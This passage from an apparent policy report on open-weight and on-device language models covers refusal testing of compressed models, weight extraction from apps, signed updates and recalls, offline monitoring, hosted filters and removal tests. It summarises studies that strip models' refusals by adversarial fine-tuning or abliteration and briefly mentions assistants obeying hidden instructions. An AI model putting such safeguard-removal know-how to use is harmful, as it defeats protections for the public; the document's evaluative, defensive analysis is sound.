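- The range of plausible increases in harmful answers extends above 5 points.
- The compressed version repeatedly gives dangerous, detailed help that the original refused.
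- Refusals of legitimate requests rise by more than 5 points, unless the manufacturer can justify the loss.

The 5-point limit follows the margin Kaya used. A stricter limit would make sense for the most dangerous subjects, but testing against it would take many more requests.

Suppose the original answers 30 of the 600 harmful requests with the translation adapter, and the 4-bit version on chip C answers 54. The 4-bit version answers 36 requests that the original refused and refuses 12 that the original answered, a net increase of 24 requests, or 4 points. Since 48 of the 600 verdicts changed, *c* is 8% and the margin is 1.9 points. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.9 points. The top of that range is above the limit, so this configuration is blocked even though the measured increase is below it.

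The manufacturer should repeat the test with fresh requests, because some of twenty full tests will look bad by chance. Kaya found that an apparent effect in Qwen3-4B shrank and was no longer statistically significant on new prompts. If the problem persists, the manufacturer can ship that adapter at 6 bits on chip C if that version passes a full test, or compress the model by another method and test it again. It should also fully test the 4-bit translation adapter on the other chips that have had only spot tests.

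Each update to the base model invalidates all sixty test results. With three updates a year, the plan requires 60 full tests and 120 spot tests annually, which is a good reason to offer fewer adapters or update the base model less often.

### When consumer hardware catches up

The high cost of running a large model is a weak safeguard, and a risk judgement that relies on it soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the practical lag might be longer, because developers of small models may tune them more closely to the benchmarks.

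Muse Glimmer offers a more recent comparison. It scored 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and 83.5% on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 83.3% on GPQA Diamond for o3 in April 2025, when these were among the leading models. That suggests Muse Glimmer is about 12 to 16 months behind the leading models. The estimate is rough because the companies ran the tests differently and similar scores on two benchmarks do not make the models equally useful. Even so, the lag is shorter than the time most laptops stay in use.

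Meta's risk assessment of Muse Glimmer shows how such a judgement can become outdated. On six tests of biological and chemical knowledge, the model scored roughly in line with others of its size and below Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model, so Meta concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta inferred a moderate or lower risk because the stronger Muse Spark had already received that rating. This inference is reasonable for the model's capabilities but weaker for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, since a smaller model may be easier to manipulate.

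The comparison with Kimi K3 is not enough on its own. If every developer accepts a model because a more capable one is already public, the accepted level of risk rises with each release and nobody decides whether the total risk is tolerable. A developer should therefore also set a fixed limit, such as how much practical help the model may give a novice with a dangerous task.

The weights installed on a laptop do not become more capable with age, but people find new jailbreaks and connect old models to new tools. The laptop manufacturer should therefore date its risk judgement and repeat it at least every six months. It should reassess the risk sooner if someone publishes a method that removes the model's refusals, or if the manufacturer gives the assistant a new ability, such as sending e-mail or running code.

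## On-device models: protect, update and recall the installed copies

If the laptop manufacturer finds a problem when it reassesses the model's risk, it can use its updater to replace the model on most of the machines, which the publisher of a repository release cannot do. The updater does not stop owners from copying the weights, but how much that matters depends on whether the weights were already public.

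### Open weights on a device, and closed weights an owner might extract

In the laptop case, anyone could download the base model before the first laptop left the factory, so an owner who copies it from the disk gains little. Hiding the file would be mostly wasted effort. The manufacturer may still want to protect its five adapters, which it trained itself.

Apps can use Google's Gemini Nano and Apple's on-device model, but the companies keep the weights closed, even though the files are stored on a great many devices. If one device owner extracts the weights and uploads them to a repository, the model is released without the company's approval, a model card or an access gate. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) forbid app developers to extract the weights, but people who download a leaked copy have not agreed to those terms.

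Only closed weights need to be kept secret, but tampering is a danger for both open and closed weights. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI, cites research on hiding malicious code in model files. Such code could harm the owner of either kind of model.

### How well apps protect their models

The best-known measurement of how well apps protect their on-device models is old. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and identified 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt the model. The team then used deliberately simple tools to recover models from 66% of the apps it tested that did encrypt them.

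The 66% probably applies only to the apps that the team could run. The paper also reports that the 18 distinct models it recovered appear in 347 apps, or 43% of all apps with protected models, which is still a high share. Suppliers sell the same model to many developers, so one leak affects 19 apps on average. The problem is worse for a phone or laptop maker, because a single extraction exposes the file on every device.

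Later figures show no sign that app developers have solved the problem. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a tool that automatically extracted models from mobile apps and could run 82.73% of the models. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that watermarks models already inside apps, with a reported success rate of 81.14% in a test on 403 Google Play apps. A watermark can help an owner prove theft but does not prevent it. The test result also suggests that outsiders can alter many of these models.

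The three studies used different apps and definitions of success, so the figures do not show a trend. Most of the models that Sun and colleagues recovered did jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, so their results are weak evidence about a language model that the operating system itself stores and protects.

### What encryption and protected hardware add

Encryption protects a model in transit to the device and on its disk. But the device has to decrypt the weights to produce an answer, so the key and the readable weights must both be on the owner's machine at some point. Encryption therefore stops casual copying and makes a serious attempt harder. Sun and colleagues recovered a model that its developers had encrypted several times over.

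Protected hardware goes further by decrypting and running the model in an area that the rest of the system cannot read. *THEMIS* calls this a robust solution but notes that few mobile systems have adopted it and that third-party models are hard to support. "Robust" may overstate the protection, since *Amulet* (2025), which proposes a faster way to use such hardware, cites one study of weight theft from protected areas and two on the insecurity of designs that keep only part of a model inside. These partial designs are attractive for large models because protected memory is limited and slow to use.

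A company with closed weights should use these measures because they make a leak less likely and may delay it. But when deciding whether to release a model on devices, the company should assume that someone will eventually extract it. It should therefore test the weights without their outside filters, as it would for an open-weight model, and consider whether it could accept their publication. If it could not, it should keep the model on a server.

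### Who accepts the terms of a preinstalled model

A preinstalled model has no download step at which the owner could accept its terms, and neither does one that arrives in an update.

In May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* that Chrome had downloaded Gemini Nano without asking and downloaded it again after he deleted it. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on a Mac too. An article from The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Chrome’s AI features may be hogging 4GB of your computer storage* (2026), makes the narrower claim that Chrome downloads the model in some cases when certain AI features are on. These accounts are compatible if the features are on by default. According to TechBriefly's *chrome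 accused of downloading 4gb ai file without user* (2026), Google replied that owners have been able to disable and remove the model since February 2026. That lets owners opt out, but it isn't evidence that they agreed to a use policy.

When there is no download step, companies attach their terms to use or bind the app developer instead of the device owner. Under Apple's *Developer Program License Agreement*, developers who use the Foundation Models framework, which gives apps access to Apple's model, thereby agree to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements and to maintain "reasonable guardrails" that support them. Device owners accept a separate document, the *Apple Intelligence Usage Terms*, by using the features, and accept any changes to it by continuing to use them.

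Google's terms for Gemini Nano require app developers to follow a prohibited use policy, leave the safety features in place and keep the model out of clinical practice. Developers also may not put it in an app that people under 18 are likely to use. These terms bind the developer, not the user, so a fifteen-year-old who uses such an app does not breach them. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their apps.

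A developer can build an open model such as Muse Glimmer, which has an Apache 2.0 licence, into a desktop app. The licence sets no limits on use, but the developer can add rules to the app's own terms. Those rules cover only the app, so an owner who moves the weights into another program still has the permissions the licence grants.

| | Apple's model | Gemini Nano in an app | Muse Glimmer in an app |
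|---|---|---|---|
| What the app developer accepts | acceptable use requirements and a duty to maintain guardrails | a prohibited use policy and a ban on extracting weights | duties to pass on the licence and notices |
| What the device owner accepts | usage terms, by using the features | only what the app's own terms contain | only what the app's own terms contain |
| Who can enforce limits on use | Apple, against developers and owners | Google, against the developer | the app developer, inside the app |

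Apple has the strongest means of enforcement. Its developer agreement lets it remove apps that break new requirements, and its usage terms let it suspend or disable AI features at any time without notice. But enforcement also depends on detecting breaches. Apple's terms list usage volume and patterns among the signs of unreasonable use, but according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces Foundation Models Framework for Developers to Leverage AI* (2025), the on-device model also works offline, where Apple presumably can't monitor either.

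Apple could help enforce an open model's licence, because it requires developers to comply with the licences of any open-source software in their apps. It could act against an app that leaves out the Apache notice. This would protect attribution, which few applications preserve, but it would not limit how people use the model.

Usage terms can also leave honest developers unsure what they have agreed to. Apple's command-line tool for its models has a legal notice that bars programmatic use "except as expressly permitted". In *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, a developer asks Apple whether an app may use an interface that the tool provides.

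The laptop manufacturer should show its terms when an owner first opens the assistant, keep them to one screen, and show them again after any important change. On company laptops, an administrator will often accept the terms for the staff. Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* examined the policies of 30 developers and concluded that they are hard to enforce. Enforcement is even harder when the assistant runs offline.

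### Signed updates, gradual rollout, rollback and expiry

The manufacturer can do more through its update channel than through its terms. It signs the hash of each new version, and the updater on each laptop refuses any file that fails the signature check. A valid signature proves that the file came from the manufacturer unaltered, but not that the new model is better.

Such channels already exist for other models. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page, an Android system service keeps that model up to date. MSPowerUser's *Here Are Google's Top 3 AI Announcements for Android* describes a Google service that downloads the right version of a developer's own model for each kind of device. An open model inside an app can therefore have a controlled channel too.

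A gradual rollout restores the control that federated training lost, because the manufacturer can release updates in stages. It might send a new version to 1% of laptops for two days, then to 10% for two more, and then to all of them. If a fault appears in the first stage, the new version has reached at most 100,000 laptops.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, is fastest if each laptop keeps that version on its disk, which takes about 4.5 GB for a model with 8 billion weights at 4.5 bits each. The updater should normally refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a faulty one that still has a valid signature. To allow a rollback, the manufacturer can sign the old weights again under a new, higher version number.

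Some faults can be handled without a new model. If only the translation adapter is faulty, the manufacturer can switch translation off by sending a signed settings file of a few kilobytes. Replacing the full model would require each of ten million laptops to download 4.5 GB, or 45 million GB in total.

Expiring permits can disable faulty copies on laptops that miss the update. For example, the assistant could need a new permit from the manufacturer every 90 days and stop working without one. After finding a serious fault, the manufacturer would stop issuing permits for the faulty version, and every laptop with unmodified software would stop using it within 90 days. A 30-day permit would disable the faulty version sooner, but the assistant would also stop working for any owner who was offline for a month.

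### One million laptops after a month

Suppose the manufacturer discovers that a version no longer refuses most of the requests it used to refuse, and releases a fix to everyone at once. Within a week, 60% of the laptops install it, and within a month 90% do. The table is again based on the assumption that each laptop handles 20 requests a day and that one request in 10,000 is harmful.

| Time since the fix | Updated laptops | Laptops with the faulty version | Harmful requests it receives per day |
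|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10 million | 20,000 |
| One week | 6 million | 4 million | 8,000 |
| One month | 9 million | 1 million | 2,000 |

It is hard to tell which of the last million laptops are still in use, because the manufacturer's server receives nothing from them. Some are in drawers and will never process another request, while others work every day without a connection.

A faster response would reduce total exposure, measured in laptop-days, most in the first week. If owners update at a steady pace between the dates in the table, the faulty version runs for 49 million laptop-days in that week and another 57.5 million in the next 23 days. If 80% of owners updated in the first week, and still 90% after a month, the total would fall from about 107 million to 77 million.

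The delay before the fix matters even more. If the manufacturer needs 30 days to notice the fault, the ten million laptops run the faulty version for 300 million laptop-days before anyone starts to update. A gradual rollout with two days at 1% and two at 10% would add nearly 40 million laptop-days, so an urgent fix should move through shorter stages. The manufacturer could also switch the affected feature off everywhere while it tests the fix.

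### Copies that no update can reach

An update replaces only the copy of the model that the manufacturer's software manages, because that software has to fetch it. If an owner has copied the weights to another computer or loaded them into a program such as llama.cpp, nothing there fetches the manufacturer's updates, verifies its signatures or checks for its permits.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the ten million laptop owners has copied the faulty version. That makes 1,000 copies, and any of them could end up on a public site, where people could download it thousands of times. Even if every laptop updated overnight, these copies would remain. An attendee at a US government workshop called open-weight models "impossible to retract", and the same applies to a closed model once someone has extracted it.

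A recall therefore works well for ordinary owners who don't want the faulty version, but badly for people who do. The manufacturer can report what share of its laptops runs the fixed version, but it should not say the old one has been withdrawn from circulation. If the fault is in the compressed file or an adapter, the manufacturer should also tell the base model's developer and any site that hosts a copy.

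### Privacy and incident data

Because the delay before a fix can do more harm than slow updating, the manufacturer needs to learn about faults quickly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) surveys this problem for the US standards institute. It draws on three workshops held in 2025 with more than 250 participants and on a review of 87 papers. The report catalogues difficulties and sets no requirements. Its workshop quotations are anonymous and come from notes, so they show what practitioners worry about but not how common each problem is.

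The report divides monitoring into six categories, and an offline laptop can supply data for some far more easily than for others. Operational data, such as records of crashes and slow answers, are easier to supply because they contain nothing the owner wrote. Functionality and human factors are harder to monitor because the manufacturer has to know whether an answer was good. Monitoring security and compliance usually depends on knowing what people asked, which an offline assistant keeps private. Large-scale impacts may not be visible on any single device.

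One attendee asked how to monitor an air-gapped system, one with no connection to outside networks, but the report gives no method. It also relays a warning that removing names from incident reports may not hide people's identities, because the times and details of their activity can identify them.

Apple's developer agreement covers a tool that recognises nudity and graphic violence in pictures on the device, and it forbids apps from sending any information about the results off the device. On a plain reading, that rules out even a count. The rule protects people's most private pictures, but it also prevents developers from learning from their users' devices how often the tool is wrong.

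The laptop manufacturer has roughly three sources of information:

| Source | What the manufacturer receives | What it misses | Risk to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-style reports | the version, chip, adapter and type of failure, with the text if the owner agrees | harmful answers that the software does not recognise as failures | low without the text, high with it |
| Aggregate statistics | totals for each version, such as the share of answers the filter blocked | rare faults and the reasons for a change | low, especially with secure aggregation and added noise |
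| User reports | the owner's own account, often with an example | anything owners don't notice, don't mind or caused on purpose | the owner chooses what to share |

User reports are the best way to learn what went wrong, but few people send them. Rao and colleagues quote an attendee who expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Suppose a new version gives one owner in 10,000 a harmful answer each day, and one in fifty of those owners reports it. If the first stage of a rollout covers 100,000 laptops, there would be ten harmful answers a day but only one report every five days, on average. If that stage lasted two days, there would be about a two in three chance of receiving no reports.

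Aggregate statistics cover far more laptops but can miss a serious fault. Suppose the filter checks only answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. If a new version of the model no longer refuses any requests, the share of blocked answers rises from 1.000% to at most 1.009%, because so few requests are harmful. In the first rollout stage, that means about 180 extra blocks a day on top of 20,000. Random variation alone is around 140 blocks a day, and a change in people's habits could easily have a larger effect. The same statistics would quickly reveal a filter that had started to block 2% of legitimate answers.

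A short self-test would give a clearer signal without using anything the owner wrote. While a laptop in the first stage is idle, the assistant would answer a few dozen fixed test requests, and the laptop would send back only its configuration and the number of requests refused. Across thousands of laptops, a collapse in refusals would be obvious. The test would use some battery power, and the manufacturer should still ask permission. It would cover only faults that someone thought to test for, so the manufacturer also needs the user reports. A button beside each answer should let the owner see and edit what will be sent.

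These measures are unlikely to catch deliberate misuse. Rao and colleagues found little tracking of terms-of-service violations even among organisations in general, and a person who misuses an offline assistant will not use the report button. A company can more easily monitor requests that a device sends to its servers, but this assistant sends none.

### The case against forced updates and remote disabling

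Forced updates and expiry would make recall more effective, but they take control away from the person who bought the machine. Hanff complained about Chrome partly because the file came back after he deleted it. An owner may also have good reasons to keep an old version. A translator may have checked its output for months, and a researcher may need the same model to repeat an experiment. Each base update changes all sixty configurations in the laptop case, so some owners will get a version that is worse for their work.

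The conflict is worse for people who choose an offline assistant because they travel, have a poor connection or handle confidential documents. An expiry date requires them to connect anyway, and the assistant may stop working when they can't connect.

The update channel is itself dangerous. Whoever steals the signing key can put a harmful model on millions of laptops within days, and a government or a new owner of the company could order changes that have nothing to do with safety. Apple's right to disable features without notice would permit arbitrary recalls as well as justified ones. Requiring two separate teams to sign each update and publishing a log of all signed versions would make abuse harder to carry out and easier to detect.

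Forced updates also don't stop the people whose misuse worries developers most, since they can move the weights elsewhere. The argument for forcing updates is therefore strongest where an ordinary owner's faulty assistant could hurt someone else. For example, an assistant that can send e-mail and obeys instructions hidden in a message is a danger to everyone in the owner's address book. If an assistant writes clumsy summaries, it mainly affects its owner, who can decide whether to tolerate them.

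For the laptop case, a reasonable policy is to make ordinary updates optional and keep the previous version available. If a serious fault could harm others, the manufacturer could switch off the affected feature, tell the owner why, and leave the rest of the assistant running. Owners without a connection should be able to install the fix from a USB stick. Some laws require manufacturers to supply security updates, and the risk of product liability may push a company towards more forceful measures. But a duty to offer a fix does not by itself justify disabling an owner's laptop because they declined it.

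## Hybrid systems: check which safeguards survive without the hosted part

The laptop manufacturer needs a month to get a fix onto nine million machines, whereas a company that filters requests on its own servers can improve the filter for every customer at once. But if the company has also published the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The company therefore needs to know how dangerous the model is without its servers, because someone determined to misuse the model will choose that version.

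### Three designs and what a user keeps after disconnecting

*Position* (2026) groups the ways a developer can limit a model's abilities into three layers: choosing its training data, changing its weights during training, and placing guardrails around the finished system's inputs, outputs and tools. When someone downloads the weights, the download leaves out only the guardrails.

Inkling, which Thinking Machines released in July 2026, is an example of open weights with optional hosted safeguards. Willison reports in *Inkling* (2026) that the model has 975 billion weights and an Apache 2.0 licence. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), anyone can download the full weights from Hugging Face, and customers can also fine-tune the model on Tinker, the company's hosted service. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the provider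 of such a service can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. A user who switches from Tinker to the downloaded weights keeps the whole model, including its trained refusals, but is no longer subject to those controls. The main obstacle to switching is hardware, since the weights take up about 1,950 GB at 16 bits each.

In another design, the developer publishes a base model but withholds a module or adapter that contains a dangerous skill. The clearest examples come from research. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved knowledge about biological and cyber threats into removable parts of existing open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They propose giving authorised users the complete model and the public a version without those parts. Disconnecting from the developer's servers removes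 no safeguard, because the public download never contained the module.

A developer can also combine open weights with hosted tools, search or memory. The AI search company Perplexity sells a service called Deep Research. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, infer from public statements that it runs on DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with web browsing added. A user who leaves the service can download R1 and connect it to a different search tool. If a service stores documents or notes on earlier conversations, a departing user keeps only what the service lets them export.

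| Hosted part | What the user keeps | What the user loses | Can an outsider replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | the whole model and its trained refusals | checks on requests and answers | yes, but a misuser has no reason to |
| Withheld module | the model without the removed knowledge | the removed knowledge, if the user had access to it | by further training, or with a leaked copy |
| Tools, search or memory | the whole model | the tools and any data the user cannot export | easily for web search, less easily for private data |

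### The removal test

The decisive test is to remove the hosted part, or replace it with something an outsider could obtain, and measure what dangerous capability remains. The developer needs one set of results for the system as sold, so that customers know what to expect, and another for the weights alone after adversarial fine-tuning, in which testers train the model to comply with harmful requests. Only the second set shows what publishing the weights makes possible.

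For the hosted-filter case, the test would have four steps:

1. Disconnect the filter and check whether customers' software stops or carries on without it. If it carries on, every outage turns the system as sold into an unfiltered one.
2. Fine-tune the weights to comply, within a stated budget, and confirm that the model is still useful.
3. Replace the hosted tools with ones that anybody can get, such as a public search engine.
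4. Compare the results with a limit set in advance and with other models that are already available.

The check on usefulness matters because if testers ruin the model while removing its refusals, its poor answers will make the weights look safer than they are. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model complies with harmful requests and keeps its general abilities.

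A more skilled or better funded attacker may also get further than the testers did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour after realistic tampering. A removal test can therefore show that the weights are too dangerous to publish, but a good result shows only that this team, with this budget, found no serious problem.

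### What the removal tests have found

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built free software for comparing a model before and after someone removes its safeguards. They estimated "effective dangerous capability" as

share of harmful requests answered × accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects

The safety gap is the difference between this figure with and without safeguards. To measure compliance, the team used over 1,100 harmful requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and had a language model judge the responses. To measure accuracy, it used WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that models seldom refuse because they are mostly harmless in themselves.

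The team tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights. The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, and the altered ones answered up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. If an attack raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the estimate rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy, and from 0.04 to 0.81 for one with 85% accuracy. The two models therefore look almost equally safe with safeguards on, and the larger one looks more dangerous only once they are removed.

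The measure is crude because WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knew nothing but answered every question would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that it may overstate the danger if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones used as proxies. The result also depended on the method of attack. Fine-tuning usually made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while abliteration, the procedure the Apertus team used, left their quality almost unchanged. Testers should therefore try more than one method.

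A month later, Wallace and colleagues published a much more expensive test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for both and a command line for cybersecurity.

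The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The released version's scores alone are a poor guide to what the model can do. On one set of questions about biological threats, that version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline. The altered version still scored below the experts on finding errors in laboratory procedures.

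In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. Every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so testing the weights without a search tool would have understated the risk. But in cybersecurity, the model didn't use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The developer with the hosted filter should test each dangerous subject with and without substitute tools.

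OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how these results entered the release decision. The company asked whether attackers could bring the model to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It answered no to both, noting that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how capable those could become. That would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the error is on the cautious side. The assessment is weaker because OpenAI judged its own model. All the comparisons also date from 2025, so they are of little use in judging whether a model released today is safe.

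In a newer removal test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests. It found that they gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats beyond what existing open-weight models provide. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release and reached similar conclusions. The company's account includes no scores. It describes training the models to comply but not the further training in dangerous subjects that OpenAI tried, so the test may represent a less capable attacker. The company also accepts that showing that a model stays behind the most dangerous ones is not sufficient.

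### A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests

In the hosted-filter case, suppose that 30% of all use passes through the developer's filter, which catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks. If harmful requests are equally common on the filtered and unfiltered routes, the filter catches

0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5%

of all harmful requests. The developer could truthfully advertise a catch rate of 95% while more than seven in ten harmful requests went through.

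Assuming equal rates favors the filter, because people who plan to misuse the model have a reason to avoid it. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 harmful requests come from people who deliberately run the weights alone, and the other 400 are split between the two routes in the same proportion as ordinary requests. The filter then checks 120 harmful requests and catches 114, or 11.4% of the total. If only 2% of harmful requests take the filtered route, it catches 1.9% of the total. Blocking a request may not prevent any harm either, since the user can try it again on the downloaded weights.

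A better filter would make little difference. If misuse rates are equal for hosted and downloaded copies, raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% increases the overall share caught from 28.5% to 29.7%. Moving another 10% of users to the hosted service would increase it to 38% even with the 95% filter, but the people who switched would probably be the least likely to cause harm. The developer also has to guess the 30% hosted share, because it has no record of what people do with downloaded copies.

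### Withheld modules: how far the evidence goes

A withheld module could avoid this problem because the public weights would lack the dangerous knowledge. This works only if developers can separate that knowledge from everything else the model learns.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this during training. Normally, every training text can change any of the model's weights, but gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights a text may change. Texts about viruses, for example, might change only one small group of weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The refined method also worked better than data filtering when texts weren't labelled correctly, because much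 of what the model learned from them still ended up in the removable weights. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Because each module can be kept or deleted, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as leaving that subject out of training, and malicious fine-tuning was about equally ineffective at recovering the knowledge in both cases.

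The team got similar results by training a base model on filtered data, then teaching an ordinary adapter the dangerous subject. A company could adopt this approach more easily, using existing tools. But performance fell when several adapters ran together, and when half of the training data had no labels, removing an adapter was less effective than removing a module.

Jin and colleagues start from a finished model, which avoids training from scratch. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. They copy the experts that the router uses more for dangerous texts than for ordinary ones. They then train the copies on dangerous texts and the original experts on ordinary ones, and train the router to send the two kinds of text to separate experts. Finally, they delete the copies and remove some of the dangerous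 knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model.

| Study | Size of models | Starting point | Evidence on recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million weights (Wikipedia test) | training from scratch | 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, against 13 million after ordinary unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | training from scratch | about as resistant as data filtering |
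| Jin and colleagues | up to at least 35 billion | finished models | WMDP biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% after ordinary fine-tuning |

Jin and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that a developer can keep improving its own model without bringing the dangerous knowledge back, but weaker evidence about an outsider who trains the public version on dangerous texts. The best of the nine unlearning methods in the comparison rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3% under the same training, close to the original model's 83.2%. But Jin and colleagues' own procedure reattaches the removable experts for this further training and deletes them again afterwards, so the experts can absorb dangerous material in the meantime. An outsider who downloads the public version doesn't have these experts.

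Restoring the knowledge may also take little compute. Training on the 92 million tokens in Shilov and colleagues' experiment required about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations (by the rule of thumb of 6 × weights × tokens), which takes minutes on one modern data-centre chip. Larger models would need more compute, but as with data filtering, the attacker's main obstacle is probably getting suitable texts.

An attacker who gets the module itself does not need to train anything. The base model is public, so one copy leaked by an authorised customer would let anyone restore the complete system. The developer should therefore keep the module on its own servers. Modules of the kind Roland and colleagues built have parts in every layer of the model, so in practice the developer would host the complete model, not just the module.

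Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the work with Roland's team, warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Anthropic has not used the method in its production models, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete real tasks. Roland and colleagues add that larger models fell further behind an unrestricted model of the same size on the removed subjects, but still knew more about them than smaller models did. A release decision depends on how much the model still knows, so a developer cannot assume that a large model is safe because the module made a big difference.

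### The case for hosted safeguards anyway

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated misusers remain a concern. A person who asks a hosted service for help with a crime and gets a refusal may well give up.

Hosted filters can also prevent unintended harm. A shop's customer service assistant might give dangerous advice to someone in distress, or obey instructions hidden in a web page. The shop wants to prevent both, so it has no reason to avoid the filter. If the developer learns of a new jailbreak, it can update the filter the same day. Hosting also lets the developer check who its customers are and notice attacks that affect several of them at once.

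*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports filters for similar reasons, but it also explains that their benefit may shrink over time, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for unskilled users to download. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. Once such a version is easy to run, the hosted filter stops far fewer unskilled misusers, although it still protects the shop.

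It is reasonable to count the hosted filter when judging the safety of the service, but to ignore it when deciding whether to publish the weights. The developer can also publish a version of the filter for people who run the model themselves. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models serve a similar purpose. Attackers can more easily find requests that a filter misses when the filter is open, so a developer might publish a simpler version than the one it hosts.

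### A model card for a system that changes

The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues applies to one release and checkpoint. In a hybrid system, the weights can stay the same for a year while the filter changes every week. The card therefore has to state which configuration each claim describes. For the hosted-filter case, the main results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Configuration | Harmful requests answered | Dangerous test tasks completed |
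|---|---|---|
| System as sold, with filter version 14 and tools version 6 | 1% | 1% |
| Published weights alone, unchanged | 12% | 5% |
| Weights after adversarial fine-tuning | 97% | 31% |
| Weights after adversarial fine-tuning, with a public search tool | 97% | 44% |

The 1% in the top row is a fair claim to make to customers, but the decision to publish the weights depends on the 44%. The table also shows why the developer has to test the whole system. The system answers more than the 0.6% of harmful requests predicted by multiplying the filter's 5% miss rate by the model's 12% answer rate, because a cleverly disguised request is more likely than others to get past both.

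The gpt-oss model card already reports tests of adversarially fine-tuned versions as well as the released model. But Thinking Machines described its removal test in a blog post, and Willison found Inkling's card much shorter than he had come to expect from US companies. Such test results belong in the model card because people who download the weights will look for them there.

The card should link to a version record for the hosted part. Each entry needs the date, the new version number, what changed and which tests the developer repeated. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework recommends new tests after a material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or release mode. A hybrid developer should add changes to the filter's settings to that list. If the developer loosens the filter to reduce false alarms, the catch rate might fall from 95% to 85% even though the hash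 of the published weights stays the same. The framework also calls for disclosure of whether monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answer, and a filter update can change that coverage.

Customers need notice before a change that affects them. For a planned change or closure, 90 days would give most of them time to test the new version or install their own filter. The developer should make an urgent safety fix immediately and explain it afterwards. If it closes the service, it should state that the results for the system as sold are no longer valid, but keep the results for the weights, because people will go on using the weights.

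## Hybrid systems: using hosting companies and staged access as control points

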